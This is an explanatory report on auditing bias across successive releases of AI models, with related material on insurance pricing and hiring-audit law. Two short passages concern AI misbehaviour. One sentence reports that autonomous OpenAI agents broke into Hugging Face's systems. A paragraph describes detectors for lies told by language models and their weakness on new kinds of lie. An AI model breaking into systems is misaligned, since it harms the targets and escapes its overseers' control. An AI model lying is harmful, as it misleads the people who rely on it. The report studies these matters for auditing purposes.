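*Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) reports how many queries its test needed to audit ordinary yes-or-no classifiers. The test stops when it can accept or reject a model, or after 4,000 queries. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, it took about 200 queries to reject models with a gap of 17 points and about 2,400 for models with a gap of 9. When the gap was measured only among people who should have received a yes, and was about 8 points, 70% to 80% of the audits ended without a verdict, although the models were over the limit. Unlike the betting test, this test has no exact guarantee against false alarms, and it wrongly rejected one compliant model in 2 of 20 runs.

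### The same model with different arithmetic

All these methods treat a model as fixed between updates. But computers round numbers, and the amount of rounding depends on the chip, the software and the number format. A model that accepts everyone who scores at least 0.5 can accept a person with a score of 0.5001 on one machine and reject the same person with a score of 0.4999 on another.

In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) measured how often this happens and whether it affects fairness audits. They gave records from four public datasets on income, employment, mortgages and hospital readmission to two open language models, with 4 billion and 24 billion parameters. They kept the models, records and acceptance thresholds the same and varied how the computer did the calculations.

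Strict 32-bit arithmetic gave the same decisions as a more precise 64-bit reference. For the smaller model, none of 204,204 decisions changed on any of three chips. A faster setting that rounds numbers to about three significant digits before multiplying them changed 41 decisions on one Nvidia chip and 39 on another, and many of the people affected differed between the two chips. It changed none of the audit verdicts the researchers had planned to test, but in a later check with survey weights, one gap moved from 4.999 percentage points to just over the limit of 5.

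Compressed formats had larger effects. Companies often run models with 8-bit numbers to save memory and computing time. For the smaller model, an 8-bit set-up changed 3,654 decisions, or 1.8%.

The clearest change in an audit came from the larger model, which predicted from 20,000 census records whether people had a job. With strict arithmetic, it classed 45% of people as employed, and the gap between men and women was 5.7 percentage points. This was above the researchers' limit of 5 points, so the model failed. With the 8-bit set-up, it classed 54% of people as employed and passed because the gap fell to 4.2 points.

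Zhang and Chu caution that the 8-bit version "is not shown to be fairer". It passed mainly because it selected more people. When they adjusted its threshold so that both versions selected the same number, the gap was 5.4 points and the model failed again. The 8-bit set-up also used different software, so the change can't be attributed to rounding alone.

The original fail was uncertain too. Its 95% interval ran from 4.3 to 7.0 points, so under the three-verdict rule the auditor would have reported insufficient information. For the smaller language model and two conventional types of model, compressed formats changed 6 of the 17 pass-or-fail verdicts whose interval included the limit, and none of the other 43. For the larger model, they changed 2 of 5 and none of the other 15. Giving a pass or fail only when the interval excluded the limit would have prevented all these reversals. It wouldn't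 prevent every reversal, because when the researchers later tried a different threshold, the 8-bit set-up passed a test that the smaller model had clearly failed.

Control pairs cannot reveal this problem, because the 8-bit set-up returned exactly the same scores each time. An auditor would have measured no noise and might have mistaken the smaller gap for a real improvement. Zhang and Chu recommend that auditors record the number format, software and chip, and repeat the audit under every set-up the company may use. An outside auditor currently cannot verify any of these details when the model runs on the provider's own servers.

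Rounding is a minor source of change compared with training. When the researchers retrained a small neural network on the same data with only a different random starting point, 6 of its 60 audit verdicts changed. Developers usually change much more than the starting point between two releases.

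## How to audit a developer's successive versions, and what the record can show

An auditor who wants to follow a developer from one release to the next has to plan before the first release, because old models and the records of which model answered disappear. A version-tracking audit ties each wave to an identified version of one developer's system. None of the audits described so far did this completely, though Facchini's came close in 2026.

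### Before a release

The auditor first writes out every prompt with the names and other details filled in, and saves it. Facchini could show that the wording was the same in both Septembers only because the script had saved these prompts.

The auditor next computes a hash of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character. The auditor can keep the files private but publish the hashes before the release, so that others can later check that nobody rewrote the test after seeing the results.

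Some test cases should stay unpublished, because companies may fix only the cases they know about. Results on a finite, recognisable test set cannot guarantee how a system will behave on other cases. If a disparity shrinks on the published cases but not on the unpublished ones, the improvement may not be general. This comparison requires the two sets to be similar. The elite premium varied from pitch to pitch, so the auditor should choose at random which cases to publish. The provider also receives every case the auditor sends, so it makes sense to replace some of the unpublished cases after each wave and keep the rest for comparison.

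The auditor also writes down the main measure, the decision margin and the rule for when to stop testing.

More names are usually a better use of calls than more repetitions. Facchini used six names for each origin and sent each name 150 times. The reported spread implies that average amounts really differed between names by about √(4,643² − 2,677²), or €3,800 (as a standard deviation), while single answers varied by about €32,800. The standard error of the average for one origin was therefore

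√(3,800²/6 + 32,800²/900) ≈ €1,900.

With 50 names sent 18 times each, the number of calls is still 900, but the standard error falls to

√(3,800²/50 + 32,800²/900) ≈ €1,200.

### When the new version arrives

The auditor tests the old and new versions on the same day, alternating between them and choosing at random which version gets each case first. Facchini instead sent the calls in blocks, and GPT-5.6 Sol's elite premium rose by 0.15 within a single run. An auditor who had tested an old version in the first half of the run and a new one in the second could have mistaken that rise for an effect of the release. Facchini recommends alternating in future audits.

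The auditor then repeats the full audit of each version on another day. The difference between a version's two runs shows how much results vary without a new release.

For every call, the script saves the model name it requested, the name in the response, the system fingerprint if there is one, the time, the settings, the full answer and any failed attempts. In 2026 the requested and returned names matched in all of Facchini's calls, yet Claude's premium rose within five weeks, so a matching name does not prove that nothing has changed.

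When the returned name is missing, the provider's bill can help a little. For three of the four models in the 2025 wave, the amount of text billed was within a few percent of Facchini's own records. But a bill shows only the model name the customer paid for, so it can't confirm which weights produced the answers.

The auditor scores both the decision and the amount, because DeepSeek's premium moved from one to the other between versions. The auditor also runs a smaller set of the same cases through the app on the same day. The old version may disappear from the app as soon as the new one arrives, so the auditor needs to run cases there regularly before then.

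### How many calls this takes

Suppose a developer releases four models a year. The auditor uses three scenarios, one of them unpublished. Each run of a scenario takes 5,400 API calls, as in Facchini's audit, while an app run takes 2,400 questions.

| Part of the audit | Runs a year | Calls per run | Calls a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| API: 4 releases × 2 versions × 2 runs × 3 scenarios | 48 | 5,400 | 259,200 |
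| API: current version, one scenario, in the 8 months without a release | 8 | 5,400 | 43,200 |
| App: once a month and after each release | 16 | 2,400 | 38,400 |
| Total | 72 | | 340,800 |

The total is about a third more than Facchini used to test models from five developers over 13 months. Facchini's October run of Claude took 66 minutes, and at that speed the 56 API runs would take about 62 hours. The app part would take 32 days at Wang and colleagues' self-imposed limit of 150 questions every three hours.

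Facchini calculates that two runs of 5,400 calls can detect a change in the elite premium of about 0.10. Running each version twice lowers this to about 0.07, and two app runs of 2,400 questions can detect a change of about 0.15. The calculations assume that every answer is independent, so the smallest detectable changes are actually larger, especially with few names.

An auditor with less money could use one scenario and run each version once per release, which takes 43,200 calls a year. That audit would still compare old and new versions fairly on the day it was run. But it could not show whether a difference would recur in a second run or a different scenario, and both problems appeared in Facchini's results.

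### What the results can support

The table assumes that the change is larger than the decision margin and larger than the usual difference between repeat runs.

| Observed pattern | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The new version differs from the old one on the same day, in both runs | The release changed the result | Whether the cause was the weights, the default settings or a filter |
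| The old version also changes between two dates | A change on the provider's side, if the auditor's prompts and settings stayed the same | Whether the provider changed how it serves the model or replaced it |
| Both versions shift by a similar amount between two dates | A cause they share, such as the servers or the auditor's own script | Which of these it was |
| The app changes but the API does not | A change in the product layer | Whether the company rewrote the system prompt |
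| The API changes but the app does not | A change specific to the API, or one that the app's own instructions offset | Whether the two run the same model |
| The returned model name changes but the requested one does not | The provider redirected the name | How much of any new disparity comes from the new model |
| The system fingerprint changes but the results do not | An update with no detectable effect on this test | Effects on other tasks or groups |
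| The gap in amounts shrinks while the gap in decisions grows | The disparity changed form | Whether anyone intended this |
| The gap shrinks on published cases only | An improvement that may be limited to those cases | Whether the developer targeted them |
| Two runs of one version differ as much as the two versions do | No conclusion about the release | Whether a larger audit would find a difference |

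The product layer is everything the company puts between the user and the model, including the system prompt, safety filters, memory, search tools and the software that chooses which model answers. When only the app changes, the cause may not be the system prompt, even though prompts are easy to edit. Only one of the three changes behind Claude Code's problems in spring 2026 was in the system prompt.

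A change in the app's answers can also come from outside the company's product. If the auditor's account has memory switched on, for instance, earlier test questions may affect later answers. The auditor can rule this out by asking each question in a new session without personalisation.

### Causes that look the same from outside

Suppose a dated snapshot gives women 5% less than men in March and 9% less in June. The provider may have compressed the weights into a smaller number format, moved the model to new chips, added a safety filter or replaced the model without changing its name. Any of these changes could produce the same shift in the answers. Sending more queries would measure the 4-point increase in the gap more precisely but would not reveal its cause.

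The company's records could narrow this down. A dated history of the system prompt would show whether the wording changed between the waves. A hash of the weights, computed on the machines that answer requests, would show whether the files had changed. Server logs could link each test call to the model, number format, chip and filters that handled it, if the auditor saved each call's identifier and the company kept the logs.

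Each record has gaps. A different weight hash does not prove that the company retrained the model, because compressing the same weights also changes the file. An identical hash rules out new weights but not a new filter. The auditor also has to trust that the company hashed the file that produced the answers. A prompt history shows what changed in the prompt but does not measure how much the change affected the answers.

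To separate the effect of new weights from the effect of a new prompt, the developer would have to test all four combinations of old and new weights with old and new prompts. Suppose the gap between two groups is 5 points with the old weights and old prompt, 7 with only a new prompt, 6 with only new weights, and 12 with both. The prompt alone adds 2 points and the weights alone add 1. The other 4 points of the increase appear only when both change, so they can't be attributed to either one alone.

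### How much access an auditor needs

Cen and Alur argue that auditors should at minimum be able to send a system queries they choose. One of their reasons is that an answer to a known query is direct evidence about the system, whereas evidence from code or training data is less conclusive. Query tests are also cheap to repeat, can cover situations that have not happened yet and do not force a company to reveal trade secrets. Answers from a hosted model are weaker evidence than this suggests, because the auditor can tie them to a model name and a date but not always to a version.

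Experimental evidence supports the view that queries are enough to measure a fairness gap. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained 1,650 small classifiers with different gaps between two groups. They then trained neural networks as auditors to estimate those gaps. Some auditors received only the classifiers' answers, while others also received scores and internal calculations. Each estimate used between 4 and 100 queries.

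For all but the smallest auditors, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1. More access to the classifier reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This is roughly as expected, since the gap is a difference between two averages of the classifier's outputs, and an auditor who sees enough outputs already has the information needed to estimate it.

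Access mattered much more in two other tasks. In one, the auditor was checking whether a company reported its model's real answers. An auditor who saw only yes-or-no outputs did no better than guessing, however many queries they made, but seeing the model's scores and internal calculations helped. Auditors tracking versions would face this problem if they relied on the company to run the test for them. Sending their own queries through an ordinary customer account gives them at least some protection.

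The third task was to detect lies by four large language models. Goyal and colleagues scored the detectors on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On average, a detector that used one internal layer scored 0.92 after training on 100 conversations, while one that used only the text and word probabilities scored 0.90 after training on 3,000. But even with full access and the most training data, the detectors were unreliable. Their average score fell from 0.99 on the kind of lie they had been trained on to 0.67 on new kinds, and for one kind of lie more access made the detectors worse.

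The fairness experiment used classifiers with only five inputs and measured one overall gap. It does not show how many queries an auditor needs to compare two chatbots, or to find a disparity that affects, for example, only older women in one city. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that testing every possible input may be impractical, in which case examining the system's internals could help an auditor infer how it treats untested inputs.

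The opposing case is strongest when auditors need records of real people. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) simulated audits of two models, one predicting who would reoffend and the other who had healthcare coverage. The auditor received summary statistics, or individual records with or without the model's outputs. Common privacy protections, such as removing details from individual records or anonymising them, could make even simple comparisons between groups much less accurate.

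This does not undermine paired tests, because invented drivers and founders have no privacy to protect. But a paired test cannot show how many real applicants a disparity affected, or whether the model makes more mistakes about one group. Auditors need real people's outcomes for that, and Zaccour and colleagues warn that companies usually decide what data to share. A company could appear cooperative while releasing poor data that leaves a disparity hidden.

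Working inside a company does not guarantee good access either. After autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, three researchers carried out the only external investigation. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers had six days in OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They could not query the main model involved, which is the one form of access that Cen and Alur consider essential.

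Query access is probably enough to find out whether a disparity changed at a release, if the old version is still running. Explaining the change requires the company's records. Goyal and colleagues suggest that auditors and companies could trade one resource for another, such as more queries in place of a look inside the model. An auditor tracking versions might gain most from continued access to old models after customers have lost it, which is easier for the company to provide than a look inside the model.

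### Yearly audits and audits after a change

A yearly audit is easy to schedule and enforce, but its results can be out of date for most of the year. If a developer releases a new version every three months and the audit falls on a random date, the next release is on average six weeks away. For a company that always uses the newest model, the audit then applies to the version in use for an average of one-eighth of the year, and at most a quarter if it takes place on release day.

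An audit triggered by a change avoids this delay, but only if somebody notices the change. Facchini proposes that companies repeat their audits after a retirement notice, a redirected name or a new system fingerprint. The article cites an earlier proposal to run fairness tests whenever a company changes its own machine learning system. With a hosted model, another company makes the change and may not announce it. Facchini's triggers might have missed Claude's jump in October. A fingerprint can also change without affecting behaviour, so some triggered audits will find nothing.

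A full comparison at every announced release combined with a small monthly check works better than either alone. Some rules already combine scheduled reviews with reviews triggered by changes. Cen and Alur list a Canadian directive that requires federal bodies to review their assessments of automated decision systems on a schedule and when the systems change.

The rules should also specify what happens when an audit is inconclusive. Cen and Alur compare the starting assumption of a statistical test to a legal presumption. If the law presumes that a new version is as fair as the old one, an auditor with too little data cannot stop its release. If the company has to show that the two are equivalent, it could not use the new version on the same data without further testing. The second rule gives the company a reason to pay for a larger audit.

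### New York's hiring law

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates unless someone has audited it for bias within the past year. The city's *§ 5-301 Bias Audit* applies the same limit to continued use. The deadline depends on the age of the audit, regardless of whether the model has changed.

Employers also have to publish a summary of the audit and the tool's distribution date. That date could help a reader identify the version, but if a vendor's tool calls a hosted model, the model can change without a new date.

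The selection rates in these audits normally come from records of real applicants, which may cover several versions of a model. Suppose the old model selected 50% of women and 50% of men, and the new one selects 35% of women and 50% of men. If each model assessed half the women in the records, the combined selection rate for women is 42.5%. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is then 0.85, above the 0.80 threshold often used in US employment law, but the ratio for the new model alone is 0.70, which is below it.

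*Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) reports that the duty was still in force in August 2026. Enforcement had been weak. People can complain to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection if an employer skipped the audit, the summary or the required notices, according to NYC DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. But 75% of the test calls that the state comptroller's auditors made to the city's 311 hotline never reached the department.

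DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The department agreed to make most of the recommended improvements. It can impose penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day.

By November 2026, the New York City agency that enforces the audit rule had a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). The law firm expects tougher enforcement and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. Better enforcement would catch employers with missing or faulty audits, but an employer with a valid audit of a model that has since been replaced could still be following the rule.

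Newer state laws do not require a yearly audit. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, and from using zip codes as a proxy for protected groups. The Illinois law covers employment, so it does not stop the insurers that Huang and Hooker studied from pricing by zip code. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, requires notices instead of audits. Cunningham and Witt note that courts there may still consider evidence of anti-bias testing in discrimination cases, so employers have some reason to keep a record of each version.

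### The EU AI Act and car insurance

The EU AI Act comes closer to a triggered audit. Companies that provide high-risk systems have to assess them before sale and again after a substantial modification, and monitor them in use. Facchini points out that this monitoring, under Article 72, lasts for the system's whole lifetime, but finds no notice period in the Act for changes to the general-purpose model such a system is built on. A company that sells hiring software may therefore have to monitor a model that another company can change without warning. It can hardly judge whether a modification is substantial if it does not know about it.

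The Act originally set August 2, 2026, as the start date for most of the high-risk duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for listed uses such as hiring. Anyone relying on these duties in late 2026 will need to check which date applies.

The Act's list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance but not for car insurance. New York's law covers only hiring and promotion. So neither law would require an Italian car insurer to repeat a birthplace test after changing its prices. Repeated audits of car insurance still depend on insurance regulators and on outsiders who can request quotes.

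## Whether persistence in prices predicts the next model release

In 2024, drivers born outside Italy still paid more for car insurance than matching drivers born in Milan, as they had in 2020. Rondina and colleagues call this a "problematic permanence of discrimination across time". The finding is limited evidence about whether disparities in AI models will last as long, because the two audits covered one market and AI developers change their systems for different reasons than insurers do.

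### Persistence is not drift

Persistence means that nobody removed a disparity between two waves, while drift means that the system's behaviour changed. On the cheapest quote, the median surcharge for a Naples birthplace was €27 in 2020 and €29 in 2024. This result would appear if insurers never changed their formulas, but also if they rebuilt them every year and found birthplace useful each time. The similar surcharges therefore neither show drift nor rule it out.

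A disparity can also persist while the system drifts. GPT-4.1 gave elite founders more money in all three waves of Facchini's audit, but the premium shrank by about a fifth in the first year.

Persistence helps predict the next version only if the company had a chance to remove the disparity. An insurer that revises its prices every month and still has a surcharge after four years has kept it through 48 revisions. GPT-4.1 is a fixed, dated snapshot, so the persistence of its premium over a year is little evidence of whether a newly trained OpenAI model will have one.

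Bayes' rule shows how much the Italian result should matter to someone forecasting an AI release. Suppose the forecaster sees a 70% chance that the next release will keep some disparity, and then learns that the Italian surcharge persisted. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by

P(surcharge persists, if the release keeps its disparity) / P(surcharge persists, if it doesn't).

If the same causes sustain both disparities, this ratio might be 0.8/0.4, which would raise the forecast from 70% to 82%. If insurers have their own reasons to keep the surcharge, it would probably persist whatever AI developers do. The ratio might then be 0.8/0.75, which would raise the forecast only to 71%. These probabilities are invented, but they show that the price audits help the forecaster only if insurers and AI developers keep disparities for the same reasons.

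### What the two might have in common

The best argument for a shared cause is that both kinds of system have to judge people on little information. An insurer knows only a few details about a new customer, including birthplace. The models in Facchini's audit had little information besides the founder's university. As long as such a detail seems to predict something, a company that refits or retrains its system will probably use it again.

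New models also learn from much the same text as old ones. Facchini expected the elite premium in every model because the training data reflect investors who rewarded an elite education in the past. Other biases are just as widespread. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) collected more than 4 million judgements from 19 models that labelled texts. Names and other subtle cues to identity shifted the labels in line with racial stereotypes. Törnberg compared models with each other rather than with their successors, but if 19 models share a bias, a new model probably has it too.

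Finally, outsiders have little power over insurers or AI developers. The Italian regulator's letter about birthplace was not binding, and many insurers evidently ignored it. A customer who dislikes how a language model treats people can complain or switch to a rival, but can't retrain the model. Companies will usually leave a disparity in place if removing it costs money and nobody requires them to.

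### Why insurers may be a poor guide

An insurer fits its prices to claims because it loses money on customers it undercharges. Birthplace is a separate field in its data, so a surcharge based on it lasts until someone drops the field or the claims data no longer justify the surcharge. A language model has no such field. Its responses to names are a by-product of training on text, and the developer earns nothing from them. Retraining the model to write better code may change those responses unintentionally.

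Developers also train against the biases they know about, and may overcorrect. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online magazine, describes experiments in which researchers changed only the names and pronouns in résumés and interview transcripts, and the models rated women and people of colour above white men. In all 16 of Facchini's runs on the original pitch, female founders received more money than male ones. An insurer that drops a surcharge on foreign-born drivers, by contrast, would normally charge them the same as other drivers, since it has no reason to charge them less.

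Training against bias may not have caused these reversals. Facchini cites a field experiment by Gornall and Strebulaev (2025) in which human investors showed slightly more interest in female and Asian founders, so the models could be reflecting recent human behaviour. Training may also change how a disparity looks without removing it. Facchini also cites Botelho and Wang (2026), who had five versions of OpenAI's models judge identical pitches. The models avoided ranking women and minority founders last but did not make them more likely to win.

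The clearest evidence for transfer would be that developers whose old model had an unusually large gap also have an unusually large one in the new model. A gap that remains after a release in which the developer specifically tried to remove it would also favour transfer. Gaps that often change direction at a release would count against it, as would gaps that shrink soon after a public test reveals them, which happened with face analysis software. If the tested gaps shrink and similar untested ones do not, both arguments are partly right, and the forecaster needs to know which tests the developer uses.

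### Forecasting four successors

Facchini's four pairs of models allow a small test of the simplest forecast, that a successor will have the same elite premium as the model it replaces. The alternative is to predict the average of the four original models, 0.315, for every successor. The table shows Cohen's *d* and how far off each forecast was.

| Developer | Original | Successor | Miss, using the original | Miss, using the average |
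|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.03 | 0.025 |
| Google | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.01 | 0.095 |
| DeepSeek | 0.24 | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.455 |
| Mistral | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.195 |
| Average | 0.315 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.19 |

In this illustrative calculation on four pairs of models, the size of the original's premium did not help predict the size of its successor's. The two originals with the smallest premiums had the successors with the largest premiums, but this would happen by chance one time in six.

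Both forecasts got the direction right every time. But so would anyone who assumed that all language models favour elite founders.

The result doesn't depend much on the details. A forecaster in 2025 would have used GPT-4.1's premium at the time, 0.47. Predicting each new model's premium from its original would then have missed by 0.24 on average, compared with 0.17 using the originals' average. In euros, the average misses are about €17,800 and €14,900. Without DeepSeek, both forecasts miss by about 0.11. The advantage for female founders follows the same pattern. It went from 0.22 to 0.15 at OpenAI, from 0.22 to 0.25 at Google, from 0.19 to 0.54 at DeepSeek and from 0.07 to 0.19 at Mistral. Predicting from each model's original misses by 0.14 on average, compared with 0.12 using the originals' average.

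An earlier result was much more useful when the model's name stayed the same. Facchini tested five models under unchanged names in September and October 2026. Predicting that each model would keep its September premium missed by 0.10 on average, while predicting the September average of all five missed by 0.24. The earlier result was more useful here partly because the five models' September premiums ranged from 0.34 to 0.77, while those of the four originals were all between 0.23 and 0.42. The wider spread made the average a bad guess for any one of the five.

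In 2025, a careful forecaster could have predicted that the next models would favour elite founders, but not by how much. The Italian price audits would not have helped predict that DeepSeek's premium would triple.

### Advice on what to pay

Asking a language model to recommend a price or salary is closer to insurance pricing than a venture capital test is. In *What's in a Name?*, Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2024) asked models for numbers such as a first offer for a used bicycle or a starting salary. They paired each of 42 prompts with each of 40 names that Americans strongly associate with Black or white men or women, and sent each pair to GPT-4 100 times, for 168,000 answers in total.

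When the prompt gave no details about the bicycle, GPT-4 suggested offering an average of $74 to sellers with names associated with Black people and $154 to sellers with names associated with white people. The average was $61 for names associated with Black women and $226 for names associated with white men. When the prompt included the make, model and year, the offers were almost equal, at $338 and $342. When it also gave an estimated value of $500, both were $394.

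Salinas and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, which OpenAI released after GPT-4. The direction of the gap stayed the same. When the prompt gave no details about the bicycle, GPT-4o suggested $150 and $181, so the gap fell from $80 to $31, or from 52% of the white sellers' price to 17%. But when the prompt included the make, model and year, the gap rose from $4 to $9. An auditor could have reported the new version as a big improvement or as slightly worse, depending on how much detail the prompt included.

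Adding information to the prompt did not always reduce disparities. When the prompt did not describe the house, GPT-4 suggested about $3,000 more for sellers with Black-associated names than for those with white-associated names. When the prompt described the house and gave its location, GPT-4 suggested about $27,000 less for sellers with Black-associated names. In some of these answers, it stated that it assumed the white seller lived in a more expensive neighbourhood. Including a price estimate nearly closed this gap, and Salinas and colleagues report that such numbers removed the disparities in most scenarios. In one election scenario, however, a number created a gap. GPT-4 gave Black and white city council candidates the same 43% chance of winning, but when the prompt mentioned that the candidate had raised $300,000, it gave Black candidates 45% and white candidates 52%.

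The salary advice was mixed. When the prompt gave a lawyer's years of experience, GPT-4 suggested $70,900 for men and $65,665 for women. When it also gave the lawyer's previous salary, women got about $600 more than men. Software developers with Black-associated names got slightly higher offers than those with white-associated names when the prompt contained no details. Salinas and colleagues still found that names associated with Black women did worst overall, and that a few unusual names did not account for the pattern.

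GPT-4 often refused to answer when a prompt stated a person's race, but not when the prompt only suggested it through a name. This fits the idea that developers remove the form of a bias they test for and leave a less obvious one.

*Racial Steering by Large Language Models* (2024) used 168,000 prompts to ask GPT-4 for housing recommendations for people who wanted to rent or buy. It covers a single model, so it can't show whether the advice changed with a new release.

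### House prices from people, language models and conventional software

*Generative AI and Price Discrimination in the Housing Market* (Tanlamai, Khern-am-nuai and Cohen, 2026) compares several kinds of system on the same task, estimating American house prices. The researchers asked GPT-4o to estimate the price of each of 284,749 properties from details such as its size, age, zip code and school ratings, then compared these estimates with the prices that people had set.

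In simplified form, their model was

log(price) = *a* + *b* × AI + *c* × minority area + *d* × (AI × minority area) + other factors.

"AI" is 1 when the language model set the price and 0 when a person did, and "minority area" is 1 for neighbourhoods where white residents do not dominate. The gap between minority and other areas is *c* in human prices and *c* + *d* in AI prices. For GPT-4o, these were −0.227 and −0.227 + 0.084 = −0.143. People therefore priced similar homes about 20% lower in minority areas, and GPT-4o priced them about 13% lower.

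*Online Appendix to Generative AI and Price Discrimination in the Housing Market* repeats the study's comparison using other models. The table converts its results into percentages. The samples differ in size, so small differences between rows may not mean much.

| Who or what set the price | Minority areas compared with white-dominant ones |
|---|---|
| People | 20% lower |
| GPT-3.5 | 13% lower |
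| GPT-4o | 13% lower |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% lower |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 1% higher |
| Six conventional models trained on the human prices | 17% to 19% lower |
| A neural network trained on the human prices | 26% lower |

GPT-4o's gap was within a tenth of a percentage point of GPT-3.5's, so the earlier model's gap would have been a good predictor of the later one's. This is the best single example here of a disparity that carries over from one OpenAI model to a later one. But Gemini had almost no gap, so not all language models share this disparity, though they all seem to share the elite premium.

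The conventional models are closer to an insurer's pricing formula, because the researchers fitted them directly to market data. Six of the seven roughly reproduced the human gap. The neural network's gap was larger, but it predicted prices much less accurately. The language models, which had not been fitted to these listings, had smaller gaps. A disparity in market prices therefore seems to carry over more reliably to software trained on those prices than to a general language model, which is a reason not to use insurance prices to forecast disparities in an AI release.

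The researchers compared neighbourhoods rather than changing one detail of a listing, so these were not paired tests. When they added local incomes and mortgage rates to both the prompt and the regression, the human gap fell to 12% and GPT-4o's to 5%. Other differences between neighbourhoods could explain some of the remaining gaps. The researchers also prompted the model to use its knowledge of the neighbourhood's demographics, which a real estate agent might not do.

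McGill University's *New AAAI research examines AI's impact on people, platforms and markets* reports that AI reduced the gap by 8.7%. That figure is probably the effect on prices in minority areas relative to white-dominant ones. The reduction was more than a third of the human gap (0.084/0.227).

According to Facchini, the housing study also found that telling the model to ignore material about discrimination can widen the racial gap. GPT-4o's smaller gap may therefore depend partly on what it had learned about discrimination in housing. If so, a developer could widen the gap in a later release by changing how the model responds to such material.

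### Developers' own scores

AI developers publish some bias results when they release a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model with different safeguards, includes a test of political even-handedness. The test uses 1,350 pairs of prompts, with each pair containing the same request written from opposing political positions. Another Claude model judges whether the two answers are equally thorough and helpful.

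Through the API with no system prompt, Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% and its predecessor, Mythos 5, scored 94.9%. The refusal rate fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. If each pair either passes or fails, the standard error of the difference in scores is about 0.7 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the improvement. Most of the improvement came from requests for humorous political stories and for arguments meant to persuade the user.

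In the Claude app, Fable 5.1 scored about the same as other recent Claude models. The app's system prompt tells the model to treat political views even-handedly, and this instruction had probably already corrected most of what the new training improved. App users would therefore have seen little change, even though the underlying model had clearly changed.

Readers can't trace this progress by comparing figures from different system cards. Anthropic warns that its figures for earlier models differ from those it published previously because it regularly updates the tests. Only comparisons within a card are reliable, and each covers a single step from one model to the next. In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic describes the results on bias and integrity as similar to those of previous models.

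Independent measurements also show an apparent regression. In the ChatGPT app, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 Thinking did worse on the bias test BBQ than GPT 5.3 Instant. The models differ in reasoning time as well as version, so the new release may not be the cause.

Anthropic uses BBQ too, and reports accuracy separately from a bias score that is positive when a model's errors lean towards stereotypes and negative when they lean away from them. In one question, a book club has two organisers, aged 78 and 22, and the question is which one was forgetful. The right answer is "unknown" unless the text gives more information. A developer can improve the score by training a model to answer "unknown" whenever the evidence is missing. A request to fund a start-up has no such neutral answer, because the model must either turn the founder down or name an amount, even if the prompt contains almost no information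 about the founder.

Anthropic's bias and integrity tests for Fable 5.1 covered political questions, BBQ and elections. Thirteen days after the release, Facchini measured the model's elite premium at 0.71 and its advantage for women at 0.41. Each was the second largest among the six models tested that day. Nobody has run the same test on Claude Fable 5, so it is unknown whether these disparities grew, shrank or stayed the same while the published political scores improved.

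### A study that could settle it

A proper test would require researchers to record forecasts before each release. For each disparity, one forecast would repeat the old model's gap, and another would use the average gap of all current models. After the release, the researchers would run the old and new versions on the same day and calculate how far each forecast missed.

The four pairs give a rough idea of the size required. The difference between the two forecasts' misses averaged 0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.08 across pairs. To detect a true difference of 0.05 with 80% probability, the study would need about

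(2.8 × 0.08 / 0.05)² ≈ 20 releases.

Five developers with four releases each would provide them in a year, but successive models from one developer aren't fully independent, so it would be safer to plan for more.

To find out whether price audits help, the researchers would choose disparities that they can measure both in a market and in a model's advice. Examples are birthplace in insurance quotes, gender in salary offers and names in rental listings. For each, they would calculate how much of the market gap survived from one wave to the next, and estimate

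new gap = *a* + *b* × old gap + *c* × average gap of current models + *d* × market persistence + error.

If *d* is close to zero and precisely estimated, persistence in prices adds nothing to what the forecaster already knows from the models. A large *b* would mean that disparities particular to a developer's models carry over to its next release, while a large *c* would mean that the whole class of models shares the disparities. About half of the disparities should come from tests that developers already publish and the rest from other tests, to show whether training against known tests makes the old gap a worse predictor of the new one.

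*d* would be the hardest to estimate accurately, because each disparity has only one value for market persistence, however many models the researchers test. With twelve disparities, a correlation between market persistence and the models' gaps would have to exceed about 0.58 to be statistically significant.

Testing twelve disparities at 20 releases, with two versions each time and 5,400 calls per run, would take about 2.6 million calls. At the speed of Facchini's October run of Claude, that is 22 days of continuous testing. The market audits would take much longer. The two waves of the Italian audit were three and a half years apart, and most of the other markets would still need a first wave.
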